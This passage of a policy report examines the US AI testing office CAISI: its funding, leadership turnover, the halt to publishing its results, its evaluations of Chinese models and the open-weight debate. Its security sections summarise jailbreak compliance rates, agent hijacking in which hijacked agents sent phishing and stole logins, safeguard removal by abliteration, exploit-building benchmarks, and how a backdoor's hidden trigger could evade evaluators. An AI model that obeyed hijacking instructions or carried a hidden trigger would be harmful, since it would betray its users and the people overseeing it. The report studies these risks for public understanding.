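eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic has also shared non-public configurations and internal security information with government researchers, and that their findings led it to change its defences. The same article describes a case from September 2026 that shows the weakness of voluntary access. Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and only selected American organisations could use the model. UK AISI could still test it later,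 but too late for Anthropic to fix any problems before launch. CAISI might have got access more easily, since the restriction favoured Americans, but it also depends on the company's consent and would have no better protection if the company changed its mind.

### A small office without a statute

CAISI has $10 million a year to carry out all the tasks in the table, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November 2026). That is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. The AP called the office "tiny" and reported that staff had left. Some of the work, such as convening two meetings a year, is cheap. But repeatedly testing several companies' models over months, as UK AISI did with OpenAI, takes many specialists who could earn far more at the companies they test.

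CAISI also has no founding statute, so a later secretary could reorganise it by announcement, as Lutnick did. IAPS had pointed out this weakness in 2025. The House Science Committee approved a bill in 2024, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, that would have authorised a similar centre, but it did not become law, and in January 2026 the committee was still saying it "would authorize" one. A statute could fix the office's duties and require it to publish, but it would not oblige developers to submit their models unless Congress also gave the office the power to require this.

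CAISI's leadership was unstable throughout 2026. In April the White House asked CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, to resign after four days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributed this to his ties to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted in February in a dispute over military uses of its models. Some officials also linked the request to that dispute, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times.

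Burns's removal is hard to reconcile with the plan's call to recruit leading AI researchers. Most people who have helped build the most capable models did so at a company that CAISI tests. His background raised a fair question about conflicts of interest, since he would have overseen tests of his former employer, Anthropic, and its rivals. The administration could have dealt with this by keeping him out of decisions about Anthropic. Removing him instead gave other Anthropic researchers a reason not to apply.

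Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. Straight Arrow News counted him as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was also serving as its acting director.

### The halt to publication

In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409. Trump had signed the order the week before, and it gave security officials a larger role in evaluating models with strong cyber capabilities. The White House had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies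 in private.

People familiar with the matter described a contest over who should control testing. The order was a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to play a bigger part in evaluations. Some other officials resented Cairncross's influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memorandum from the same week discussed AI threats and mentioned security officials but did not mention CAISI.

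Publishing a detailed account of how a model broke into a computer system could help criminals do the same, and weapons tests may involve classified information. These risks would justify withholding particular details, but the halt covered CAISI's public assessments in general. The 2024 reports showed that the government could publish its methods and findings after a model's release.

Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The reported reason was temporary, but CAISI had still not resumed the reports by the time of the AP's story in November. By then the public had gone five months without them, while AI companies disclosed that their models had been involved in cyberattacks.

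OpenAI took CAISI's side. That June it called for the office to get more resources and responsibilities, and its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that CAISI could do sophisticated testing. A company's support for its own tester can mean that the tests are useful or that they are undemanding. CAISI found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which supports the first explanation. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer CAISI, because analysts thought security agencies might judge a model too risky and slow its release. David Sacks, by contrast, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment whoever ran it.

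### Closer to the White House

By October 2026 the office that tests models had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump had told the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the office's name now included a term that the July 2025 plan had avoided. The force is a group of officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom Trump chose to coordinate federal policy on the technology.

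The administration was also planning to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited both to help manage the office in about April, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a 12 October report by The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

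Citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, the AP reported in November that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI, which officially remained part of the Commerce Department. An informal arrangement makes it harder for Congress or the public to establish who decided what to test, or who decided to withhold a result.

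Critics fear that the administration will alter or mute findings that embarrass an industry it has promised to support. The AP did not report a case of this, but since CAISI no longer publishes, outsiders probably wouldn't notice one. Others thought that moving closer to Trump could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because CAISI cannot act on its own findings, and the people who can are in the White House and the departments. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its models. Such decisions need reliable tests, and officials are more likely to use them if the testers are close to them.

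It is less clear that the office had to stop publishing to get this influence. The evidence points against the argument that companies share more when they know the results will stay private. OpenAI and Anthropic gave CAISI access to their systems in 2025, when it could still publish, and both companies then wrote about the work themselves. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements a month before the halt. Companies may still want particular details kept secret, but the prospect of publication did not keep any of these five from signing.

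Secrecy also weakens the case for having a government tester at all. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the use of private evaluation firms, but a company can limit such a firm's access or end its contract. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing would play in that situation. CAISI does not depend on the companies for income, and it can draw on classified knowledge that a private firm may lack. Until June 2026 it could also publish its findings without asking the company first, which was its only way to put direct pressure on a developer.

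### What would show that a test changed a release

The agreements have probably met the White House's own standard, which is that officials should see risks early. Five leading developers agreed to share models, CAISI saw some of the most advanced ones before the public did, and experts from several agencies could take part. The number of tests cannot show whether officials then prepared any better for cyberattacks or weapons.

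There is much less public evidence that CAISI's tests influence releases. OpenAI's account of its work with the office does not describe a launch that OpenAI delayed or restricted because of a CAISI finding. A convincing example would need a dated record showing that CAISI reported a serious problem before the model's release and that the developer responded by postponing the launch, limiting who could use the model or strengthening its safeguards. The record should also include a second test showing whether the change had worked.

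One would also need to know what the company would have done anyway. Developers run their own tests, and a company might delay a launch because of a flaw it had already found. The best evidence would be a release plan from before the test and an internal record of why the plan changed. UK AISI's work on GPT-5 comes close to this, because the testers attacked successive versions and OpenAI linked particular fixes to their reports.

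CAISI could publish annual figures on its testing without describing any attacks. They could include how many models it tested before release, how long it had with each one, how many had serious problems, how many of those the developers fixed before launch, and how many passed a second test. A low number of fixes would not necessarily count against the agreements if few models had serious problems. The most important figure is the number of models that companies released with a serious problem unresolved. If there were several, the critics would be right that developers can ignore the results, and Congress would have a concrete reason to make some of the tests binding.

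## What CAISI's tests of Chinese models found

Most of CAISI's work on American models stayed private, but between September 2025 and July 2026 it published five evaluations of Chinese models. It did not need the developers' consent for most of these, because anyone can download and test an open-weight model.

In the plan's section on free speech, the White House told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. In the section on national security risks, it told CAISI to assess adversaries' systems more broadly, including their adoption and any backdoors (hidden behaviours that a developer builds in for later use), but did not mention publishing the results.

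| Chinese model | Developer | Published | American models compared | What CAISI reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | 30 September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, narratives, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 12 December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Capability, narratives, adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Capability, cost |
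| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | 17 July 2026 | Mainly Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 23 July 2026, with UK AISI | Leading closed models | Cyber capability, safeguards |

The GPT models and gpt-oss, an open-weight model, come from OpenAI. Opus and Mythos come from Anthropic.

### How far behind the Chinese models were

CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, for its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation. Some were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

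That percentage is a ratio, and the gap varies widely between benchmarks. In the scores CAISI published with its Kimi K2 evaluation, Opus 4 solved 66.7 percent of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and V3.1 solved 54.8 percent, so Opus 4 solved about 22 percent more. On CVE-Bench, a cyber benchmark, Opus 4 scored 66.7 percent and V3.1 scored 36.7 percent, so Opus 4 solved 82 percent more. Their science and knowledge scores were much closer.

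Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at that time but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The gain was modest in software engineering, at less than two points, but larger on CVE-Bench, at almost fourteen. On one set of mathematics problems it scored 93.1 percent, slightly ahead of GPT-5.

By the time it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) was expressing the gap in months. It estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

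p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimated each model's capability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points of capability multiplies the odds of success by ten.

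V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about fourteen times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving, V4 Pro would succeed about 7 percent of the time. The eight-month figure comes from matching V4 Pro to the American model it most resembled, GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

Results varied a lot between benchmarks, which a single score doesn't show. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but it scored 44 percent to Opus 4.6's 60 on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language.

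DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. CAISI got a different result, partly because it used benchmarks such as PortBench, which DeepSeek could not have trained on because CAISI keeps them private. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before it saw the scores, whereas developers choose which results to advertise. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

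CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026. Its overall capability was similar to GPT-5.2's, from December 2025, and its cyber capability was similar to Opus 4.6's, from February. That would make the gap about six months overall and four months in cyber. These figures don't show that China gained two months between May and July, because CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weaker fields, from the overall comparison.

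*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking skills. The testers used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and scores how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

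The testers also ran Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, poorly protected systems that an attacker has already entered.

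### What the models cost to run

In 2025 CAISI found that GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance. It was significantly cheaper on 11 of the 13 benchmarks, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. CAISI measured the cost of finishing a task, which can differ from the advertised price because a model with cheaper tokens (the units of text developers charge for) may use more of them.

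By May 2026 the cost comparison had reversed. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar capability, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. Seven months earlier Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, had presented the 2025 report as proof that "American AI dominates".

### Hijacking and jailbreaks

CAISI's security tests covered jailbreaks and agent hijacking, the kind of attack it had used against ChatGPT Agent.

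CAISI's 2025 results for DeepSeek were poor:

- With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.
- Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
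- Attackers got V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48 percent of cases and never succeeded with GPT-5, according to Cybernews.

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better, so poor resistance is not a fixed trait of Chinese models. CAISI selected the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each situation, and none worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open-weight models but less time than the American closed ones.

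The results on misuse were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

For an open-weight model, these figures are a minimum. Anyone with the weights can remove the model's tendency to refuse, either by retraining it or by using a technique called abliteration. In a joint report with the House's select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars.

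### How CAISI scores official narratives

CAISI's first narrative test had 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese, according to iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This ratio doesn't show how common such answers were.

The Kimi K2 evaluation is more informative because it has a defined score. The evaluators have a list of Party talking points for each question. A model's "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of those points that its answers agree with.

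In an invented example, the evaluators ask a model what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and they have listed four points: that the army put down a riot, that foreign forces were behind the protests, that the crackdown was necessary for stability, and that the Party settled the matter long ago. The model describes soldiers killing unarmed protesters but adds that the crackdown was necessary for stability. Its answer agrees with one of the four points, so it scores 25 percent. CAISI would then average that score with the scores for every other question.

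Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 percent in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored 7 percent in English and less in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions and talking points since the DeepSeek report, so these scores cannot be compared with the ones in that report.

The difference between languages is the most useful finding. An American company whose customers write in English would see little of the censorship, while one serving Chinese speakers would see much more, so a test in English alone would have missed most of it.

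The score does not show why a model agrees with the Party. The developer may have trained it to, or it may have learned from Chinese text that censors had already filtered. A low score also does not make a model neutral, because the list contains only one government's talking points. The score could understate censorship, since a model that declines to discuss 1989 is censoring the subject without repeating any talking points. Results on politically sensitive questions are also a poor guide to how a model will write software or answer a customer's refund question.

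### Is there evidence of deliberate backdoors?

None of CAISI's five published evaluations reports a deliberate backdoor in a Chinese model. This is only weak evidence that there are none, because the published tests were not designed to find backdoors.

A hijacking test shows whether a stranger can take control of an agent, but it could miss a backdoor that gives control to the developer or someone else who knows the trigger. The trigger could be a phrase, a date or the name of a particular company, and the model could behave normally in every test that lacked it. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger would have to find it by luck or by examining the model's internal workings, and methods for examining them are still immature. DARPA's research agenda for AI Forge treats hidden flaws planted through training data as an unsolved problem.

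The House committees came closest to addressing whether the models had backdoors in November 2026, after a seven-month investigation that included classified briefings. They concluded that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ from those of other models "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This warning about the limits of testing would be true whether or not anyone had planted a backdoor. Their report has a classified annex, so officials may have evidence that is not public.

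If an AI agent emails a company's passwords to a criminal, the company has the same problem whether the developer left the weakness deliberately or through neglect. Intent matters more to the government, because a deliberate backdoor would be an act by a foreign company or state and could be present in many American systems at once.

### Objections to the comparisons

In 2025 CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek's large V3.1 with that of only one American model, GPT-5 mini, and Cybernews pointed out the difference in size. CAISI replied that the two performed at a similar level, which is the right basis of comparison for a buyer who cares about results. The finding is still fragile, because it showed only that one American model was cheaper. For V4 Pro, CAISI explained that it had excluded American models that performed much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token, which left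 only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro came out ahead, so this method did not guarantee that the American model would win.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. It did not test Z.ai's paid service, and warned that results there might differ, especially on security and safeguards. A hosted service can add filters that block dangerous requests, or censor more than the model itself does. CAISI's results are useful to companies that run the weights themselves, but they are a poor guide to how a Chinese developer's app will behave.

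In the security tests, CAISI ran the American models GPT-5.5 and Opus with their developers' additional filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had none. Part of the American models' advantage may therefore come from the filters. CAISI defends this setup as the way customers would use each product. It ran the capability tests on American models without those filters, so an ordinary customer would get less help with hacking from these models than the scores suggest.

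Lutnick gave CAISI the job of defending American AI abroad, and he used its DeepSeek report to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That mission gives CAISI a reason to choose tests that American models win.

The published results give some protection against this. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was often cheaper, that Kimi K2 was barely censored in English and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. It also reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check that it had set up their models properly. UK AISI, which works closely with CAISI but has no mandate to promote American AI, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber tasks. CAISI's comparison with Opus 4.6 implies a gap of four months. Outsiders have less protection against selective publication, because they cannot tell what CAISI tested but did not publish.

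### What the results mean for American developers

These evaluations also include results for American models. In the GLM-5.2 report, Anthropic's Mythos Preview ranks first on ExploitBench with 57.2 percent, against 40.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.5 leads on another set of hacking challenges. A customer or competitor can read the scores as a government comparison of the two companies, even though the report is about a Chinese model.

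The results do not always favour American developers. In the Kimi K2 evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 56.2 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, and OpenAI's gpt-oss solved 42.6 percent. Kimi K2 Thinking was therefore the more capable choice for a business that wanted to run its own coding model. But a month after its release, it had less than 5 percent of the downloads that gpt-oss had a month after its own.

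The gap also affects how long an American developer's caution can protect anyone. The White House wanted American models tested as a preview of what adversaries would soon have, and CAISI estimated the lag at roughly four to eight months. Events in September 2026 fit that range. According to the House committees, an American frontier developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release. The developer had a commercial interest in the claim, but NIST also judged the Z.ai model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

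The length of that delay may depend partly on how well American developers detect and block distillation, the practice of training one model on answers extracted from another. Chinese companies trained their models partly on answers from American ones, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI.

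### What remains unpublished

CAISI continued to publish results on Chinese models for a time after the June 2026 order to stop publishing. CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and the Kimi K3 results followed six days later. The halt the Associated Press described in November was therefore less complete for Chinese models than for American ones.

The halt does not explain every gap, either. CAISI published the V4 Pro evaluation a month before the order, and that evaluation has no results on narratives or security. None of the three evaluations from 2026 has a narrative score, so the public cannot tell whether newer Chinese models are more or less censored than those of 2025, which was the question in the plan's free speech instruction. The public also cannot tell whether CAISI has privately looked for backdoors, or whether other Chinese developers have made their models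 more resistant to hijacking, as Z.ai apparently did. An American company choosing a model in late 2026 would need those answers for the version it planned to install.

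## Open-weight models: encouragement and its security cost

The White House argued for open-weight models in the plan right after telling CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship. Startups can adapt open-weight models without depending on a closed-model provider. Businesses and governments with data too sensitive to send to an outside company can run them on their own machines. Academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments, although many developers that publish weights don't release the training data.

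The fourth reason is influence abroad. The White House thought open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value", so it wanted America to have leading ones. But it did not ask any agency to persuade developers to publish their weights. It called that decision "fundamentally up to the developer" and said the government should create a supportive environment.

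### Five offers of help

The White House attached five recommended actions to this argument:

- NIST, OSTP and the National Science Foundation should work with industry to develop a financial market for computing power.
- Agencies should partner with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models, data and software through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool for academics.
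- They should also build a lean, lasting organisation to run that resource.
- OSTP should publish a new national plan for AI research.
- The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, should bring interested groups together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

The most unusual idea is a financial market for computing power. A company that needs thousands of chips often has to sign a long contract with one of the largest cloud providers, which few startups or universities can afford. The White House pointed to commodities, which people can buy for immediate delivery on spot markets or for later delivery at an agreed price on forward markets. With a similar market for computing, a startup could buy six weeks of chip time today for a training run next spring. An hour of computing is less uniform than a barrel of oil,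 though, because its value depends on the chip and the connections between chips. Buyers and sellers would need an agreed unit, which may be why the plan gives a role to NIST, the government's measurement institute.

None of the five actions pays companies to publish models. Nor do they favour American open models over Chinese ones, so a small business that followed the government's advice in 2026 could easily have adopted a DeepSeek model.

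The clearest evidence of what the actions achieved is indirect. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China reported that the United States still lacked a competitive open-weight alternative to Chinese models. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, they recommended a national initiative that would combine public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. The research pilot was already supposed to supply public computing power, so the recommendation suggests that the pilot had not reached the scale a competitive open model needs, although it may still have helped academics.

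### Who published weights, and why

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the month after the plan came out. The plan is unlikely to have prompted the work, since training would have had to start earlier, but OpenAI could release the model knowing that the White House approved of open-weight models. Meta released Muse Glimmer a year later. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a November 2026 Reuters report carried by CNA, also lists Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam among American open models.

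Beam came out in early October 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the model has 501 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each request. This design, called a mixture of experts, makes a large model cheaper to run. The newsletter also reports that Nvidia had invested about $800 million in the startup Reflection and was discussing closer ties.

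Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, so it gains whenever more companies run models themselves, whoever trained them. Companies that sell access to their models have the opposite incentive, because publishing their best model's weights would give the product away. OpenAI, for example, published the weights of gpt-oss but not those of GPT-5. These commercial motives better explain who publishes weights than anything the White House offered.

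### How American open models compare with Chinese ones

In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed American models in cyber tasks. But a business that wants to run its own model cannot get the weights of closed models, so it has to compare open models with each other. In December 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was well ahead of gpt-oss at fixing software.

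A year later the House committees still thought no American open model offered "the price and performance the market demands". They were judging what businesses will buy, not reporting test scores, and Beam had been available for less than two months when they reported.

American use of Chinese models has also grown on OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many models and counts the tokens. Straight Arrow News reported in July 2026 that Chinese models had accounted for more than 30 percent of weekly American use on the service since February, up from an average of 11 percent the year before. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the House report's finding that 60 percent of token requests from America in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. In October the three most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, according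 to CNA.

OpenRouter's data can mislead in both directions. The committees warned that it could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because it omits models that companies run on their own servers. But it also omits large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and people who use a routing service are already comparing models. The Chinese share of all American AI use could therefore be much lower than 30 percent.

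Price is a large part of the appeal. The committees found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. That probably overstates what a customer saves, since CAISI's comparisons had shown that cheaper tokens do not always make a task cheaper. Uren notes that the committees did not work out the cost of running an open model on private servers, including hardware.

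Companies also gave the committees reasons for using open models that were close to those in the plan. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, said that closed models offered "limited flexibility". Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model. Thomson Reuters told Reuters, which it owns, that it had substantially retrained Qwen and ran it entirely on its own infrastructure. The White House was right about why businesses would want open models, but Chinese developers met much of the demand.

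### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A developer that sells access to a model can correct mistakes after release by adding filters, banning customers or withdrawing the model. It loses these options once it publishes the weights, and users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards. Copies keep working whatever the developer or a government later decides, and people adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

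The committees gave the recent example of an attacker who breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days of each other in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case suggests that criminals already use open models against well-defended targets. Another open model, or a closed one with its safeguards bypassed, might have worked as well, so the case does not show that the attacker needed this one.

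The plan's section on open models does not mention misuse, and no recommended action would stop an American developer from publishing the weights of a model that CAISI had found dangerous.

The administration kept this position when it became more involved in testing. In early August 2026 the White House settled a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Leaving open models out of the review is hard to justify on security grounds, because a developer can often fix a flaw in a closed model soon after release, while a review before release may be the only chance to catch a serious problem in an open one.

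The usual reply is that Chinese weights circulate regardless of what American developers do. This is a good argument for letting American companies publish models no more dangerous than the open Chinese ones, because a criminal would gain little from having another, but a weak one for publishing the best American models. If those are about six months ahead in hacking, publishing their weights would let attackers download that capability about six months sooner, and defenders would lose that time to fix their software. Aschenbrenner made a similar distinction in 2024 when he welcomed open models that lagged the frontier by a couple of years. A lag of only months protects people for much less time.

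Supporters of open models also argue that they help defenders, who can adapt them to look for flaws in their own systems. Attackers can use the same models, so the benefit depends on whether defenders find and repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them. That may be realistic for a bank with a large security team, but it is much less so for a small hospital running old software.

### The fight over Chinese models

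The administration considered restricting Chinese open models while it was promoting open models in general. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that officials discussed in 2025, including draft supply-chain rules that Commerce circulated that summer, around the time the plan came out. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four.

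Moonshot revived the argument on 17 July 2026 by releasing Kimi K3. According to the evaluation platform Arena, the model beat the most advanced American models at some tasks, such as designing web pages in code, though Moonshot said the model trailed the best from Anthropic and OpenAI overall. Some officials who had opposed restrictions, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by then. The table shows the 2025 measures and those that followed.

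| Measure | Proposed or considered by | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Put Chinese AI labs on the Entity List, a trade blacklist | Commerce in 2025; Treasury Secretary Bessent raised it again in July 2026 | Not carried out |
| Warn companies about Chinese AI labs | National Security Agency and National Cyber Director in 2025 | Shelved in 2025; security agencies issued a warning about distillation in September 2026 |
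| Make companies that host Chinese models guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | White House in 2025 | Shelved |
| Use supply-chain powers against Chinese open models | Commerce in 2025 | Shelved |
| Ban American cloud companies from doing business with the developers | Senior officials in summer 2026 | Set aside |
| Keep DeepSeek out of federal civilian systems | Homeland Security | Order made public in October 2026 |
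| Bar agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them | Two House members, in the China FIREWALL Act of October 2026 | Bill introduced |
| Bar the Defense Department from using Chinese models and their derivatives | Senate, in its defence bill for fiscal 2027 | Not yet law in mid-October |
| Make companies disclose publicly that they use Chinese models | Treasury and OSTP in November 2026 | Under discussion |

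The hosting proposal could have effectively banned Chinese models. It would have required a cloud company to promise that a model was secure and to pay if that promise proved false. No one can yet make that promise about any advanced model, American or Chinese, so a cautious company would have stopped offering the Chinese ones.

The Entity List mainly restricts what others may export to a named company, although Axios describes a designation as effectively cutting off American access without a licence. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, was already on the list but kept publishing weights, and CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 to test it. A listing can still deter American companies from working with a developer, but Zhipu's case suggests it would do little to stop people from downloading a model.

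David Sacks, who had signed the plan and was now an outside adviser, made the best-known objection on 19 July. He wrote on X that the leading closed labs, which already had a duopoly in revenue from AI models, "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition." The Week's *AI* reports that about 200 smaller technology companies argued in a letter to officials that restrictions would hurt American startups without stopping the models from spreading.

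Sacks had reason to suspect a commercial motive. OpenAI and Anthropic, both planning to go public, had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals on national security grounds, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both had a role and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had told reporters in July that he had taken no part in conversations with the administration about a ban, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

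Opponents of restrictions also had money at stake, so motives are a poor guide to which side was right. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, startups save money by using them, and Microsoft and Google run large cloud businesses. Executives at these companies and at Meta worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would lock in their lead. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wrote his first post on X on 24 July to defend open models. Nvidia also launched an alliance for open security tools, which grew to more than 230 members.

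The argument that restrictions won't stop the spread is strong when applied to criminals, who already have the files and will ignore an American rule. It is weaker as an answer to the committees' other worry, that American businesses will come to depend on Chinese suppliers. A ban on commercial use could reduce that dependence because law-abiding companies would obey it, even if hackers kept their copies of Kimi K3.

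The committees compared the danger to that from Huawei, whose cheap telecoms equipment Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The comparison is only partly right, because a developer in Beijing cannot switch off a model that runs on a customer's own servers, and the customer can test it as often as it likes. But an adapted copy is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, and the committees thought replacing a model could take months. Uren found their account of the security risks vague, since any AI system can have hidden flaws. He thought the bigger danger was that American labs would lose the market to models that were good enough and far cheaper.

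Dean Ball, the plan's main staff drafter, had joined OpenAI by the summer of 2026. On X he called the Chinese models "full AI communism", with governments supplying AI as public infrastructure instead of a product. The plan aimed to encourage leading American open models. It directed CAISI to test Chinese models but gave officials no other guidance on what to do if the Chinese models turned out to be better.

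### What the government decided

The New York Times reported that the administration backed away from the toughest options after the industry protested, and turned to making American models more competitive. Diplomacy may also have mattered, since industry officials expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, had written on 24 July that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, but in November officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies, according to CNA. But Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites a Nikkei Asia report from that month in which a source at a leading Chinese lab said developers feared a ban.

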